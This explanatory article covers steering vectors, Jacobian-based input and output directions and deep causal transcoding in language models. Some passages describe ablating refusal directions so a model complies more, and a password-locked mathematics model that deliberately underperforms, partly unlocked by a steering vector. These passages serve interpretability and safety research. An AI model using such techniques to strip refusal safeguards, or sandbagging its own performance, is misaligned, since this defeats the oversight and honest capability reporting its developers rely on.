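# Input and output directions in a neural network: do perturbations act on tokens or on abstract features?

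## What are input and output directions?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It stores its intermediate results as vectors (lists of numbers), which it revises layer by layer. Researchers can add a vector of their own to the model's state at one layer and let the remaining layers run as usual. Depending on the vector, the model may switch to another language, refuse a harmless request or change the subject.

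The *input direction* is the direction of the push at the earlier layer, called the *source layer*. The push causes a different change at a later layer, called the *target layer*, and the direction of that change is the *output direction*. It is an open question whether output directions simply raise and lower the scores of particular words or carry something more abstract, such as which country the text is about, that layers after the target layer use in further computation.

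### From text to logits

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. An embedding matrix gives each token in the text a starting vector. The model then keeps one vector at each token position, called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this view of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

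Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for a given position it computes a weighted sum over the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. In a notation close to that of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, layer $\ell$ updates the vector $h_i$ at position $i$ in two additions:

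$$h_i^{\text{mid}} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}(h_1^{\ell-1},\dots,h_i^{\ell-1}), \qquad h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(h_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Each layer only adds to the sum it receives from the layer before. A vector that a researcher inserts at layer 10 therefore remains a term in the sum at the last layer, unless a later layer happens to add its opposite. Attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, so a change at one position can affect only that position and later ones.

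After the last layer $L$ the model normalises the stream. The usual procedure subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift; some models, Llama 2 among them, skip the subtraction. The *unembedding* $W_U$ then turns the result into one score per vocabulary token. If $u_t$ is the row of $W_U$ that belongs to token $t$, the token's score, or *logit*, is $z_t = u_t \cdot \text{norm}(h^L)$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

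$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}, \qquad \log p_a - \log p_b = z_a - z_b = (u_a - u_b)\cdot \text{norm}(h^L)$$

The second equation is why people speak of directions for words. The model's preference between two tokens is the projection of the final residual stream onto a single direction, the difference between their unembedding vectors (*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, 2025).

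Normalisation divides the stream by its standard deviation, which depends on the whole vector. A large addition therefore shrinks everything else in the stream and changes some logits that the added vector does not directly affect. For small additions, one can treat the standard deviation as constant, which makes the last step linear apart from a fixed shift.

### Pushing on the residual stream

*Steering* a model means replacing the residual stream $h$ at some layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the *steering vector* and the number $\alpha$ sets its strength. In the convention of *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards a concept and a negative one pushes it away. The most common way to compute $v$, according to *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025), is the difference in means. This method runs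 the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averages the activations of each set, usually at the last token, and subtracts one average from the other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the vector's effect by comparing the model's logits with and without it.

*Directional ablation* removes a direction. For a unit vector $v$, it replaces $h$ with $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$, which has no component along $v$. Steering with a negative $\alpha$ subtracts the same amount for every input and may overshoot, whereas ablation subtracts exactly the component that is present. Cyberey and colleagues used this kind of projection to remove a gender direction at a single layer. They measured bias as the root mean square difference between the probabilities of female and male answers. This score fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, but only from 0.65 to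 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B. One possible reason for the remaining bias is that later layers can add the direction back. The better-known form of directional ablation intervenes at every layer.

What the source-layer push turns into at the target layer is a matter for calculus. Fix a prompt, and treat the target-layer vector $h_T$ as a function of the source-layer vector $h_S$. The *Jacobian* is the matrix of first derivatives of that function: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of $h_T$ changes as the $j$-th number of $h_S$ changes. For a small push,

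$$\Delta h_T \approx J\,(\alpha v), \qquad J = \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_S}$$

If $v$ is the input direction and $J$ is the Jacobian, $Jv$ is the output direction. The Jacobian is computed for one prompt, so the same $v$ can have quite different output directions in different prompts. The approximation holds only near $\alpha = 0$. A steering vector strong enough to change what the model writes may well be outside that range, and then one has to run the model with and without the vector and take the difference in activations at the target layer. Some methods, such as deep causal transcoding, search for matched pairs of input and output directions.

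The *logit lens* is a cruder tool that needs no derivatives. It applies the model's ordinary last step, the final normalisation and the unembedding, to a middle-layer vector instead of the final one (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026), skipping the layers in between, and ranks the tokens by score. This amounts to assuming that the Jacobian $J$ is the identity matrix. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, calls this assumption reasonable in late layers but finds that it holds less well in earlier ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) could not get plausible predictions from the logit lens on BLOOM or GPT-Neo, two openly available models. It also warns that even where the lens seems to work, the way a model represents a feature may drift from layer to layer.

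Researchers also apply the logit lens to steering vectors, to list the tokens that a vector would promote if it reached the unembedding unchanged. The layers in between can change the vector, so one that yields a list of French place names may not act by promoting those names. A vector that yields gibberish may still carry information that those layers use.

### Other things that go by the same names

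"Input" and "output" here mainly refer to directions in the source layer and target layer, but in the literature they also refer to at least three other pairs of vectors.

An MLP consists of *neurons*, each with input weights $w_{\text{in}}$ and output weights $w_{\text{out}}$, which can point in different directions. The neuron computes $n = g(h \cdot w_{\text{in}})$, where $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and adds $n\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues describe the input weights as keys, which detect a pattern, and the output weights as values, which the neuron writes when the pattern is present.

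A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activation as a sum of a few feature directions from a large dictionary. Each feature has an encoder vector, whose dot product with the activation largely determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector, which the SAE uses to rebuild the activation. The terms can be confusing because the decoder vector is the SAE's output vector, but it becomes an input direction in the main sense when a researcher steers with it. It then enters the model at a source layer, and everything downstream responds to it.

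A token's embedding is usually its starting vector at the bottom of the model. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) instead use "embedding" for $\lambda(x)$, the vector for a whole context $x$ at the end of the model. They call $\gamma(y)$ the unembedding vector of a word $y$, and the probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))$.

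In their account, a concept is anything that can vary while the rest stays fixed, such as male versus female in "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Each concept has a direction in each space. The unembedding direction $\bar\gamma$ is what the differences $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$ and $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ have in common. It is used for measurement, because its dot product with $\lambda(x)$ gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king", up to a positive factor. The embedding direction $\bar\lambda$ is used for intervention. Adding it to $\lambda(x)$ makes the female word more likely without changing any concept that can vary independently, such as capitalisation.

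The two directions can differ because training constrains only the probabilities. Multiplying every $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix and every $\lambda$ by that matrix's inverse transpose changes the ordinary angles between concepts but leaves every probability the same. Park and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary dot product with a *causal inner product*, under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles, and prove that it maps $\bar\gamma$ to $\bar\lambda$. They estimate $\bar\lambda$ as $\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$, where $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. When they tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with the context "Long live the", adding enough of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

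The estimate depends on the choice of inner product. The theory allows a whole family of them, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for picking one. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the right angles they report appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. This objection weakens the geometric evidence more than it weakens the "queen" result, which comes from a direct intervention. Park and colleagues also do not study intermediate layers, so their results apply only to the last step of the model.

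### Token-level and abstract action

Suppose a vector always raises the logit of "Paris". It has a *token-level action*, meaning that it shifts much the same tokens in any context, mainly because the residual stream carries it straight to the unembedding. Suppose another vector makes the model treat France as the subject of the text, so that it raises the logit of "Paris" if the question is about a capital, "French" if it is about a language and "euro" if it is about money. This vector has an *abstract action*, meaning that it works through later layers and the tokens it shifts depend on the context.

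It is tempting to test for the difference by reading what the model writes. That does not work, because a crude vector can imitate the France vector. Suppose a vector raises "Paris", "French" and "euro" together, by the same amount, in every context. When the question is about money, the model already gives "Paris" and "French" very low scores, and the boost brings "euro" to the top. When the question is about a capital, the same boost brings up "Paris". The answers are right every time, and yet the vector has done nothing except favour a fixed list of tokens. Only the logits give it away:

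| The question asks for | Logits that the "Paris" vector raises | Logits that the France vector raises | Logits that the fixed-list vector raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| a capital | Paris | Paris | Paris, French, euro |
| a language | Paris | French | Paris, French, euro |
| a currency | Paris | euro | Paris, French, euro |

We can test whether a vector acts on tokens or on abstract features by measuring the change $\Delta z(x)$ it causes in all the logits in many unrelated contexts $x$. We subtract the average change over the vocabulary from each $\Delta z(x)$, because shifting every logit equally does not affect the probabilities. If $\Delta z(x)$ is nearly the same in every context, and remains when we hold the later layers' contributions at their original values, the vector acts on tokens. If it varies with the context and disappears when we hold those contributions fixed, the vector acts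 on abstract features.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studies vectors that switch a model from calling one external tool to calling another. It splits each vector into a part along the unembedding direction of the target tool's first token and a remainder at right angles to it. Normalisation aside, the remainder cannot raise that token's logit directly, so if it still produces the switch on its own, later layers must be turning it into a change in the output. The full vectors are partly aligned with the token directions. Their average cosine similarity with the difference between the two tools' unembedding directions was 0.19 in Google's Gemma 3 4B and 0.24 in Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B, against roughly 0.013 for random directions. But a cosine of 0.24 means that only about 6 per cent of a vector's squared length lies along that difference, so the rest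 of the vector could have other effects.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment with a real France vector, which swapped Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal direction for France with the one for China across a band of middle layers. The same swap was used in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered each one correctly for China. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps made the expected answer the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials. The swap seems to act on an abstract feature, although a count of top answers alone cannot rule out a fixed boost to all tokens related to China.

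Most vectors probably fall between pure input directions and pure output directions. The unembedding acts on the whole residual stream, so nearly any added vector has some direct effect on the logits. Nearly any added vector also has some effect on what later layers compute. A vector for France, for example, may well directly raise the logit for "Paris". A vector's effect could also be constant but indirect, if a later MLP converts the vector into an increase in the "Paris" logit in every context.

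A direction can also have an abstract meaning without acting abstractly. The male-to-female vector of Park and colleagues represents an abstract concept, but they add it after the last layer, to the vector that feeds the softmax. There it acts directly on tokens, shifting the logit of each word $y$ by $\alpha\,\bar\lambda^\top\gamma(y)$ regardless of context. A vector for the same concept could act abstractly only if it were added early enough for later layers to process it.

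## How are matched input and output directions found?

Methods such as the difference in means start from a concept that a researcher has already chosen, and they give only an input direction. Studying output directions requires a method that finds them together with the matching input directions. *Deep Causal Transcoding* (Mack and TurnTrout, 2024) proposes a method that uses a single small network to imitate about ten layers of a transformer.

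### The search for large changes

Deep causal transcoding (DCT) grew out of a simpler search, which Andrew Mack (2024) described in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. He looked for vectors that, when added at an early layer, cause the largest possible change in the activations at a later one, without specifying a target behaviour. The method is called MELBO, although Mack uses that name for the problem.

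Write $\Delta(\theta)$ for the change in the target layer's activations when a researcher adds the vector $\theta$ at the source layer. In its simplest form, MELBO solves

$$\max_{\|v\|=1}\ \|\Delta(Rv)\|^2$$

where $R$ is the length of the push. The same vector goes in at every token position. Once the search has found one vector, it starts again among the directions at right angles to it, and a single prompt is enough to run it. The idea is that pushes in random directions tend to fade as they pass through the layers, so a direction that still has a large effect many layers on is probably one that the model uses.

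The search needs many steps of gradient ascent. Mack tried a shortcut on a model with 1.8 billion parameters. He steered with the directions in which the objective curves most sharply around $\theta = 0$, but they did nothing interesting at any length. He also chose $R$ by trial and error. He guessed that the steered texts all look alike when $R$ is below some threshold and quickly become incoherent as $R$ rises above it, so the best $R$ is right at the threshold.

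MELBO finds input directions only. Its objective measures how far the target layer moves and discards the direction in which it moves.

### A small network in place of ten layers

DCT keeps that direction. It averages the change over all token positions $i$ and over $n$ prompts $x$:

$$\Delta(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\ \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\Big[h^{t}_i(x;\theta) - h^{t}_i(x)\Big]$$

Here $h^t_i(x;\theta)$ is the target-layer vector at position $i$ after $\theta$ is added at source layer $s$. MELBO squared the change for each prompt and then averaged, whereas DCT averages first, so opposite changes in different prompts cancel out. DCT's output directions are therefore changes shared across prompts. This does not make them token-level, because the layers after the target can process the same change differently in different contexts.

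Mack and TurnTrout's hypothesis is that many high-level behaviours depend on circuits that are simple but spread over several layers. In their example, one layer writes a summary of the request into the residual stream ("the user wants harmful information"). A later layer reads that summary, passes it through a nonlinear gate and writes a plan of action ("refuse"). If the stretch from $s$ to $t$ contains both steps, the circuit adds one term to $\Delta$: a function of how far the push points along the summary direction, multiplied by the action direction. With many such circuits,

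$$\Delta(R\theta) \approx \hat\Delta(\theta) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \alpha_\ell\, \sigma(\langle v_\ell, \theta\rangle)\, u_\ell$$

Here $\langle v_\ell,\theta\rangle$ is a dot product, $v_\ell$ is an input direction, $u_\ell$ is the matching output direction, and $\alpha_\ell \ge 0$ is the strength of the pair, which is called a *factor*. The vectors $v_\ell$ and $u_\ell$ have length one, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function. The right-hand side is an MLP with $m$ neurons, whose input weights are the $v_\ell$ and whose output weights are the $u_\ell$.

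The approximation leaves out whatever the layers compute in more than one such step, which is one reason to keep the stretch of layers fairly short. Another is that over a longer stretch, the model may erase a direction in the residual stream and reuse it for something else. But if the stretch is very short, the search would pick up many intermediate results that the model never uses again.

One could try to fit the small network by pushing the model in thousands of random directions and recording the results. But in a space of several thousand dimensions a random vector is nearly at right angles to every $v_\ell$, so almost every trial would leave all the neurons close to zero. DCT instead matches derivatives at $\theta = 0$. If $T^{(k)}$ is the array of all $k$-th derivatives of $\Delta$ and $\hat T^{(k)}$ is the same array for $\hat\Delta$, the quantity to minimise is

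$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\,\big\|R^k\, T^{(k)} - \hat T^{(k)}\big\|^2$$

The first array, $T^{(1)}$, is the Jacobian from source layer to target layer, averaged over positions and prompts. The choice of $\sigma$ determines how much the other arrays matter.

### The linear version and its limits

If $\sigma(x) = x$, the small network is just a matrix, $\hat\Delta(\theta) = U\,\text{diag}(\alpha)\,V^\top\theta$, with the output directions as the columns of $U$ and the input directions as the columns of $V$. Its second and higher derivatives are zero, so only the first term of the loss can be improved, and the task is to write the Jacobian $J$ as a sum of factors:

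$$R\,J \approx \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, u_\ell v_\ell^\top$$

The Jacobian can be split into matched input and output directions in infinitely many ways. For any invertible matrix $M$, the product $AB^\top$ equals $(AM)(M^{-1}B^\top)$, so mixing the output directions and undoing the mixing on the input side gives exactly the same Jacobian. The usual solution is to require that all the $u_\ell$ are at right angles to one another and that all the $v_\ell$ are too. This gives the *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which is unique up to signs as long as the strengths are all different. Its first input direction is the one along which a small push has the largest effect at the target layer, the second has the largest effect among directions at right angles to the first, and so on.

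The trouble is that the model's own features may not be at right angles. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and the model had one feature for France and another for Germany. Their input directions overlap, because both are European countries: $v_F = (1, 0)$ and $v_G = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their output directions are $u_F = (1, 0)$ and $u_G = (0, 1)$. The Jacobian is then

$$J = u_F v_F^\top + u_G v_G^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

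and its SVD gives these two factors:

| Strength | Input direction | Output direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 0.63 | (0.45, −0.89) | (0.71, −0.71) |

The SVD's first output direction is France plus Germany, and its second is France minus Germany. Someone who treated these directions as the model's features would conclude that it has one feature for "France or Germany" and another for "France rather than Germany", when it actually has one for each country.

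The SVD also yields no more factors than the residual stream has dimensions, which is 4,096 in the main model Mack and TurnTrout studied. Many researchers think models represent far more features than that by letting the features' directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Mack and TurnTrout note that singular vectors of the Jacobian had produced interpretable directions in image generators, while similar methods had done less well on language models.

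The paper also tests a version that needs less compute. It projects the target layer onto 32 random dimensions, takes the SVD of the resulting smaller Jacobian to get the input directions, and multiplies these by the full Jacobian to get the output directions. This worked better than the exact SVD, which the paper takes as a sign that it is wrong to assume the directions are strictly orthogonal.

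### What the curved versions add

With $\sigma(x) = x^2$, only the second-derivative term of the loss can be improved. The second derivatives form a three-dimensional array, the Hessian tensor, and the task is to write this tensor as a sum of terms $u_\ell \otimes v_\ell \otimes v_\ell$, in which each input direction $v_\ell$ appears twice.

That repetition removes most of the freedom to mix factors. In the example with the two countries, suppose the response is quadratic, so that the true tensor is $u_F \otimes v_F \otimes v_F + u_G \otimes v_G \otimes v_G$. Rebuilding it from the input directions $v_F + v_G$ and $v_F - v_G$ gives cross terms such as $v_F \otimes v_G$, which the true tensor does not contain. These cancel only if both new factors have the same output direction, so the new factors cannot fit unless France and Germany also have the same output. In general, such a decomposition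 can recover overlapping directions, provided they do not overlap too much.

One known algorithm is guaranteed to recover roughly $d^{1.5}$ randomly chosen factors in a stream of $d$ dimensions, but its running time grows as about $d^{6}$. Mack and TurnTrout used an algorithm that needs less compute but is only guaranteed to work for far fewer than $d$ factors.

The version they recommend uses $\sigma(x) = e^x - 1$. All the derivatives of this function at zero equal one, so every order of the loss counts. As long as $R$ is small enough for the Taylor series to converge, minimising the loss amounts to maximising

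$$\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell \,\langle u_\ell, \Delta(Rv_\ell)\rangle \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell,\ell'} \alpha_\ell \alpha_{\ell'}\, \langle u_\ell, u_{\ell'}\rangle \big(e^{\langle v_\ell, v_{\ell'}\rangle} - 1\big)$$

The first sum is large when a push along each $v_\ell$ moves the target layer along the matching $u_\ell$. For a given $v_\ell$, the best $u_\ell$ is the direction of $\Delta(Rv_\ell)$, and the dot product is then the length of the change, which MELBO maximised. The second sum penalises two factors as duplicates only if both their input directions and their output directions are similar. If two input directions are at right angles, the penalty is $e^0 - 1 = 0$ even if their output directions are identical, so the objective allows any number of unrelated inputs to share an output.

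### The training loop and the scale

Mack and TurnTrout call their algorithm for this version orthogonalised gradient iteration. It starts from the directions that the 32-dimensional shortcut supplies and repeats three steps:

1. Replace the input directions with a set at right angles to one another that spans the same space.
2. For each factor, compute the gradient of $\langle u_\ell, \Delta(Rv_\ell)\rangle$ with respect to $u_\ell$ and with respect to $v_\ell$, and replace the two vectors with their gradients.
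3. Rescale every vector to length one.

The gradient with respect to $u_\ell$ is $\Delta(Rv_\ell)$, the change that a push along $v_\ell$ causes. The gradient with respect to $v_\ell$ is the adjustment to the push that would move the target layer further along $u_\ell$. The loop omits the penalty on duplicates, so only the first step keeps the factors apart. The second step then moves the input directions freely, so they can overlap. After about ten rounds, a least-squares fit gives the strengths $\alpha_\ell$. There is no proof that this procedure recovers the model's true factors. It finds 512 factors in about 30 seconds on a single H100 processor, for a 7-billion-parameter model and one prompt.

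The exponential version depends on the scale $R$. If $R$ is very small, the Jacobian dominates the loss and the ambiguity of the linear version comes back. If $R$ is very large, high-order derivatives dominate, and these are probably noisy. Mack and TurnTrout therefore look for the point at which the model's response starts to curve. They push in a number of random directions $v$, compare the actual change with the linear prediction, and increase $R$ until

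$$\sum_v \big\|\Delta(Rv) - R\,Jv\big\|^2 = \lambda$$

Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ worked for several models of about 7 billion parameters. The same $R$ usually worked as the length of the steering vector, but in one model it was too small.

The standard set-up uses layer 10 as the source, layer 20 as the target and 512 factors. The main model, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, has 32 layers, so twelve remain after the target. In a few hours of informal trials, using the same two layers also gave useful directions in a 64-layer model from the same family.

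Mack and TurnTrout compared the versions on a single behaviour, refusal. Their score is the logit of a typical first word of a compliant answer minus the logit of a typical first word of a refusal. They trained each version on 2 to 16 requests, picked its best input direction on 32 validation requests and measured the score on 100 others. The exponential version scored highest at every training size, the quadratic version beat both linear ones, and the exact SVD came last. This suggests that overlapping directions matter in practice. However, the ranking covers only the best input direction from each run and doesn't cover output directions.

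### What removing the output directions does

In one run, 240 of the 512 input directions scored above an arbitrary cut-off of 5.0 when added to the residual stream. Higher scores mean that the model leans further towards compliance. Mack and TurnTrout then asked whether these directions were noisy copies of a single one. They compared the individual vectors with the average and the top singular vector of the whole set, first by adding them and then by directional ablation. They repeated the ablation with output directions.

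| Intervention | Single directions, average score | Best single direction | Average direction | Top singular vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding input directions | 7.85 | 14.19 | 9.80 | 10.31 |
| Ablating input directions | −2.39 | 5.94 | 7.30 | 6.78 |
| Ablating output directions | −3.91 | 1.73 | 2.55 | 2.90 |

When the vectors are added, the average does better than a typical vector but worse than the best one. If all 240 were the same true direction plus independent noise, averaging should have removed the noise and done better than every one of them. The comparison is slightly biased against the average, because the best of 240 vectors is partly the best by luck, but the gap is large.

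Ablating the average direction works better than ablating any single direction. Mack and TurnTrout suggest that the model normally recognises harmful requests using one primary direction, and that it also has several secondary directions that it rarely uses but that have a similar effect when added. Ablating a secondary direction would therefore remove little, while ablating the average would remove more because it lies closer to the primary direction. This would also explain why, as they recount, Arditi and colleagues (2024) could change refusal by ablating just one direction.

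The output directions follow the same pattern, but with much smaller effects. Removing a typical one leaves the model leaning towards refusal, and removing their average shifts the score to only 2.55. So the output directions do seem to share something at layer 20 that refusal depends on, but no single one captures it well. Mack and TurnTrout had expected the output directions to represent decisions such as "refuse the request". They warn that an output direction may instead capture a side effect of the decision that happens to show up at the target layer.

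DCT searches for whatever changes layer 20 most, but the largest change may not be the one that produces the behaviour. This seriously limits what the method can show about what output directions do. The score is also weak because it is based on only two words. An output direction could contribute to refusal as an abstract decision that later layers carry out, or it could directly raise the logit of the word that opens a refusal. Ablating the direction would lower that word's logit in both cases, so the score can't distinguish between them.

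### Do many inputs share one output?

The clearest case of many inputs producing one output comes from a variant of MELBO. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, started from a layer-8 vector that made a small Qwen model write computer code. They then searched for vectors orthogonal to it and to each other that produced similar activations at layer 16, and found more than 800. The outputs are similar because the search selected for similarity, but it is surprising that so many orthogonal inputs could produce them.

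If the layers in between were linear and 800 orthogonal unit vectors each produced the same change $u$, their sum would produce $800\,u$. That sum has length $\sqrt{800}$, so a unit vector in the same direction would produce $\sqrt{800}\,u$, about 28 times the effect of any one of the 800 vectors. Either such an unusually powerful direction exists or the layers are far from linear for perturbations of this size.

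When Mack and TurnTrout tried to keep DCT's output directions perpendicular to each other during training, as they do with the input directions, training became less stable and the results less interesting. They suspect that many input directions lead to a smaller number of output directions, so forcing the output directions to be perpendicular conflicts with the model's structure.

For the 240 refusal-related factors, however, the output directions were more varied than the input directions by two measures. The average absolute cosine similarity between two input directions was 0.36, and Mack reported a lower value for the matching output directions in a later comment. The condition number, which is large when a set of vectors nearly fits into fewer dimensions, was about 38 for the inputs and also lower for the outputs. Mack pointed out that these results came from one run and that a proper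 comparison would need several. The algorithm may also be partly responsible. In its last round, it computes the output directions from input directions that it has just made orthogonal, but it also updates the input directions once more, so they may become more similar again.

Both findings could be true if each output direction has a part that matters for refusal, which all the directions share, and a larger part that doesn't, which varies between them. The directions would then look dissimilar, but averaging them would still bring out the shared part, as the ablation scores suggest. Nobody seems to have checked this by separating the two parts.

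### A question under the post

A reader of the post told Mack that they expected fewer distinct directions on the output side than on the input side, and asked whether output directions simply raise and lower the scores of tokens. The reader suggested that this depends on how far the target layer is from the end of the network. Most of a direction's effect would go straight to the unembedding if the layer were close to the end, but more of it would pass through other layers if the layer were further back.

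Mack replied that he had shared the expectation about the number of directions, and gave the mixed evidence above. On the second question, he guessed that output directions partway through a model do something more abstract than reweighting tokens, but said he had no hard evidence for this.

The two views are compatible. The twelve layers after layer 20 could produce an indirect effect, and if the reader's suggestion is right, we should expect some abstraction there. But the number of remaining layers doesn't show whether they actually respond.

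Some of the steering results make the guess plausible. In the 64-layer model, Mack and TurnTrout found a "music theory" vector that made the model explain "identity theft" as taking one song's melody and playing it over another's chords. A fixed boost to musical words might have made the model talk about music, but it seems less likely to produce a new meaning that fits the phrase. They admit they picked this example for its appeal.

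They also tested a mathematics model that other researchers had trained to give poor answers unless the prompt contained a password. It solved 3 per cent of problems without the password and 65 per cent with it. The best DCT vector raised the score without the password to 23 per cent on 100 test problems. Making a fixed list of tokens more likely could not by itself solve varied mathematics problems, though boosting a few opening words might be enough to make the model answer as it normally does only with the password. In both experiments the researchers steered with input directions at the source layer, so the results are little evidence about the directions at layer 20.

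*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), which predates the exchange, provides some evidence against the guess. It divides a model's computation into stages and reports that the hidden states align more closely with the vocabulary from about the halfway point. Layer 20 of 32 is past that point, so the output directions in Mack's main experiments may already be partly in terms of tokens. Layer 20 of 64 is well before it, so if alignment with the vocabulary is what matters, DCT should find more abstract output directions in the deeper model, even with the same source and target layers. However, the finding concerns the whole hidden state, and a small change to that state could be more or less abstract than the state itself.

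There seems to be no published test of Mack's guess on DCT's own output directions. The closest later work instead uses the averaged Jacobian to read middle-layer vectors through the J-lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which repeats the core experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, reports preliminary evidence of "meta-tokens". One example is a direction whose J-lens label is the Chinese characters for "what does this mean", and which appears to help the model deal with ambiguity. If this is correct, a direction with a readable token as its label can still have a function other than promoting that token.

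## How does a perturbation reach the output?

The reader who questioned Mack was right about the extreme case, since a perturbation made after the last layer can reach the logits only directly. A perturbation made earlier can also reach them through the remaining layers. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can write the direct and indirect effects separately.

### The direct and indirect parts

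Count attention and the MLP as separate *sublayers*, two to a layer. Suppose a researcher adds a vector $\delta$ to the stream $h_0$ at a point where $n$ sublayers remain, and let $f_k(h)$ be what the $k$-th of them adds when its input is $h$. Without the push, the stream ends at

$$h_n = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n} f_k(h_{k-1})$$

With the push, the stream starts from $h_0 + \delta$, and each later sublayer receives a changed input $\tilde h_{k-1}$. Subtracting one run from the other gives

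$$\Delta h_n = \delta + \sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[f_k(\tilde h_{k-1}) - f_k(h_{k-1})\big]$$

Leave the final normalisation aside for now. Multiplying by the unembedding then splits the change in the logits into two parts, where $\Delta f_k$ stands for the bracket above:

$$\Delta z = \underbrace{W_U\,\delta}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{W_U \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta f_k}_{\text{indirect effect}}$$

This holds exactly for a perturbation of any size. Later sublayers cannot change the first term. A later sublayer can cancel the perturbation by adding $-\delta$ to the stream, but this counts as part of the indirect effect.

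The formula describes a single token position. A vector added at one position directly affects only the prediction at that position, and it can reach later predictions only through attention. If a researcher steers only the prompt tokens, the vector can directly affect at most the first token of the answer. The rest of the answer can change only through attention or because the changed first token becomes part of the model's input.

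### A worked example

Take a model whose residual stream has two numbers and whose vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding rows $A = (1,0)$, $B = (0,1)$ and $C = (-1,-1)$. There is no normalisation. The stream is at $(1,1)$ and one layer remains, which adds

$$(6, 0)\cdot\text{ReLU}(y - 1.5)$$

where $y$ is the second number in the stream and $\text{ReLU}(x)$ equals $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. At the start $y = 1$, so the layer adds nothing. Now push the stream by $(0,1)$, which is exactly the direction of token B.

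| Where the push is made | Final stream | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −2 | A and B tie |
| After the layer | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | −3 | B |
| Before the layer | (4, 2) | 4 | 2 | −6 | A |

The perturbation directly raises B by 1 and lowers C by 1, whether it is added before or after the layer. When it is added before the layer, it also raises $y$ to 2. The layer then adds $(3,0)$, which raises A by 3 and lowers C by another 3, so the model outputs A even though the perturbation's direct effect favors B.

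The indirect effect also depends on the context. If the stream starts at $(1,0)$, the same push leaves the layer off, so A gains nothing and B still gains 1. If it starts at $(1,2)$, the layer is already on, so A gains 6 and B also gains 1.

The Jacobian at the starting state misses all of this. The layer is off at $(1,1)$ and stays off for any push shorter than 0.5, so its derivative is zero, the Jacobian is the identity matrix, and the linear prediction contains only the direct part. Beyond 0.5, pushing further in the same direction raises A six times as fast as B, and A overtakes B at a length of 0.6. The Jacobian at the pushed state $(1,2)$ is not much better, because it predicts that A will gain 6 when it actually gains 3.

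### The number of routes and their size

For pushes small enough that derivatives do work, let $J_k = \partial f_k / \partial h$ be the Jacobian of the $k$-th sublayer in the original run. The sublayer leaves the incoming change in the stream and adds $J_k$ times that change. After $n$ sublayers,

$$\Delta h_n \approx (I + J_n)\cdots(I + J_2)(I + J_1)\,\delta$$

With two sublayers left, the product expands to $I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1$. The perturbation can skip both sublayers, pass through just one, or pass through both in turn. With $n$ sublayers left, there are $2^n$ terms, one for each choice of which sublayers to enter, and only the term $I$ is direct. In Mack and TurnTrout's main experiments, 24 sublayers follow the target layer, which makes about 16.8 million terms. If the perturbation is added after the last layer, no sublayers remain and there is only the direct term.

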